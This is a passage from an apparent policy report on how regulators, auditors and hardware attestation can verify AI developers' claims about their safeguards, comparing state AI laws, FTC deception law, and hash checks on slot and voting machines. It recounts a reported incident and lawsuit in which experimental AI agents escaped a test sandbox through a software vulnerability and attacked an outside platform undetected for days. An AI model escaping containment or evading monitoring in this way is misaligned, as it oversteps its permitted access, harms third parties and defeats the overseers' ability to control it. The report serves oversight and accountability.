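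*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach as trusting developers to design their own safety practices while empowering government to verify what they say. The statute is much weaker on verification than on trust, and the report concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

The European Union's AI Act gives officials more direct access. The European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers that refuse access or supply misleading information. The Act doesn't require evaluators to compare the model they receive with the one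 the public uses, though the power to request information seems broad enough for them to try.

| Law | Who may check | What they may inspect | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The Attorney General, while the Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Published frameworks and required reports, with anything else obtained by subpoena | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The Attorney General and the new office | Required filings, plus anything the office adds by rule | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
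| Illinois's act | The Attorney General and, from 2028, independent auditors | Compliance with the act | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission and its appointed experts | Documents, the model and source code | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents and testimony that it demands in an investigation | Usually an order first, then about $53,000 per violation of it |

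New York and California define a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at that threshold and about the price of one AAL-2 audit. A developer that repeated a false claim might face several penalties, but a single fine would probably worry it less than the publicity.

### Deception law and ordinary guardrails

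None of the AI laws would help much with the travel company's claim about G. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and California's threshold is much the same. An unapproved airline ticket falls well below both thresholds. The travel company probably hasn't trained a frontier model either.

Its American customers would depend on consumer-protection law, which covers any business. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, and it doesn't have to prove intent to mislead. If G 3.2 was running when the company wrote its web page and an engineer later went back to 3.1, the company could argue good faith under a law like SB 53, but that argument would help it much less against the FTC.

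The FTC has already acted on a false claim about a technical safeguard. In 2020, it alleged that the video-meeting company Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings. Zoom settled without paying the FTC a fine, but it had to accept independent assessments of its security programme every two years. Those assessments may be more useful to a verifier than a fine, because they give an outsider a reason to keep examining the company's security.

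### Complaints against OpenAI

In February 2026, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research when the model poses a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the group said the model had reached that threshold but that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said the model's safety report had clarified when the extra safeguards were necessary.

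The two sides disagreed about what OpenAI had promised, not about what its servers were running, so no hash could have settled the dispute. A developer that writes its own framework can also clarify what the framework requires.

The larger case began in July, when OpenAI's experimental agents got out of a test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In an August letter to OpenAI, a group of state attorneys general complained that the company had failed to confirm that its isolated environment was actually isolated. They wrote that an agent had reached the internet by exploiting a software vulnerability (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

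Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the incident. New York's act might not have required a report either. It defines losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, although another category covers models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, used older legal powers against OpenAI. The state served the company with a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, the state sued under its Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and under public nuisance law.

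The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by describing robust monitoring and secure test environments. According to the complaint, an attack involving hundreds of agents lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company days later. OpenAI also told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

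No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singled out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He added that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with Bonta's office.

According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately removes protections while it experiments with models, so comparing its production guardrails with an approved copy would not have prevented the attack. An auditor with access to the test environment could have tried to reach the internet from inside it and staged an escape to see whether the monitors detected it.

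The complaint also shows how little a subpoena can produce. It says OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Investigators can go to court for more, but the settings on a server may have changed hundreds of times by then.

Florida had sued OpenAI in June under the state's deceptive-practices law, accusing the company of suppressing internal safety warnings and hiding ChatGPT's dangers (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). OpenAI told Action News Jax that it works continuously to strengthen its safeguards. Because Florida mainly accuses OpenAI of concealing risks, its case may reveal less than California's about whether particular safeguards were in place.

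### Employees who know

The people most likely to know that G was off last Saturday are the engineer who turned it off and any colleague who saw the alert. Under SB 53, frontier developers may not stop certain employees from taking evidence of a violation to the Attorney General, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees who win a lawsuit over a breach of these protections can recover their lawyers' fees.

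The whistleblower protection covers only staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who maintains request routing might notice that some customers' traffic avoids a guardrail but not be protected for reporting it. Lawmakers could easily fix this by protecting anyone who reports a false statement about a safeguard.

### Slot machines and voting machines

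Gambling regulators have compared installed software with approved copies for decades. A manufacturer submits a slot machine's program to a laboratory, which tests it and records its hash. Once the regulator approves the program, inspectors can visit a casino, hash the program in a machine's memory and compare the result with the recorded hash. They also put tamper-evident seals on the machine.

Many American voting machines go through a similar process. A federally accredited laboratory reviews the source code and builds the software from it. Local officials can then check the files on their own machines against hashes of the laboratory's copy before an election.

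In 2020, Brian Mechler, a technical examiner for Texas, found a bug in the script that ES&S, a large manufacturer of voting machines, supplied for checking the hashes. The script could report a match when it hadn't compared anything. ES&S staff had also been running the check for some local officials, so in those cases the company was checking its own machines with its own tool. An official can test for such a bug by deliberately changing one file and seeing whether the script reports a mismatch.

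In the early 1990s, Ronald Harris, a programmer for Nevada's gambling regulator, the Gaming Control Board, rigged slot machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a certain pattern. He reportedly altered the board's testing equipment so that inspectors installed the cheat while checking the machines. The scheme ended in 1995 after an accomplice tried to collect a large keno prize in Atlantic City. A second team with separately built equipment might have caught it sooner.

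### Why a cloud service is harder to inspect

A slot machine stays in one place and may run the same program for years. An inspector can open it and read its memory with equipment the casino doesn't control. The travel company's agent runs on many servers at once. An inspector in the data centre couldn't tell by looking at the racks which servers were handling bookings, and if the inspector asked to examine one, the company would choose which one to provide.

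Frequent updates are another difficulty. Suppose the company releases a new version of its agent every working day and the regulator takes ten working days to approve each one. Ten versions would always be waiting, and a fix for a newly discovered way around G would reach customers two weeks late. If the regulator approved versions faster, it would read them less carefully.

Regulators could approve the process instead. The company could release updates immediately, provided that it logs every hash, two people agree to each change, and certain settings, such as the payment limit, change only with new approval. Inspectors would review a sample of releases afterwards. This is a weaker guarantee than a casino regulator gets, because a bad version could serve customers before inspectors examined it. But it would leave a record that the company couldn't easily deny, which would help regulators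 justify a penalty.

A matching hash would also reveal less about how well G works than about how a slot machine pays out. A laboratory can calculate a slot machine's odds from its program, but if G contains a language model, nobody can calculate from its weights how many unapproved payments it will miss. G can also become less effective when attackers change their methods, even if its file stays the same.

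### Combining auditors with hardware evidence

Auditors can check more of the claim than hardware can. They can look for unguarded routes, judge whether G works well enough and find out who has physical access to the servers. A developer can also hire them now, without rebuilding its system around enclaves.

Audits are expensive. The developer usually pays for them, and it knows where the unfavorable evidence is. Customers see only a summary and have to trust whoever wrote it. Even an auditor who spends three months at a company can't say what its servers loaded the day after the audit ended. A remote attestation report, by contrast, is new for each connection, and customers can check it themselves at almost no cost.

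Neither is a good substitute for the other. An auditor of the travel company could first confirm that an independent cloud controls the machines, that the airline rejects bookings without G's signature, and that no engineer acting alone can change either arrangement. The auditor would then test G and publish its findings with b7e0…, the measurement of the audited image. Each customer's app could then check that the server still reports that measurement.

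If the measurement changed, the app would stop showing the audit as valid until the auditor had reviewed the new version. This would automate part of the expiry rule that Brundage and colleagues propose for audit findings. For a small update, the auditor could quickly review the changed lines, but a new classifier would need new tests.

The measurement can't show whether the airline has dropped its rule or the company has bought the data centre. The auditor would have to check for such changes at intervals, ideally without warning, and the contract should require the company to report them. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. For example, if the company kept inspectors away from its telephone assistant, the auditor should publish the coverage claim as unverified, even if every measurement still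 matched.
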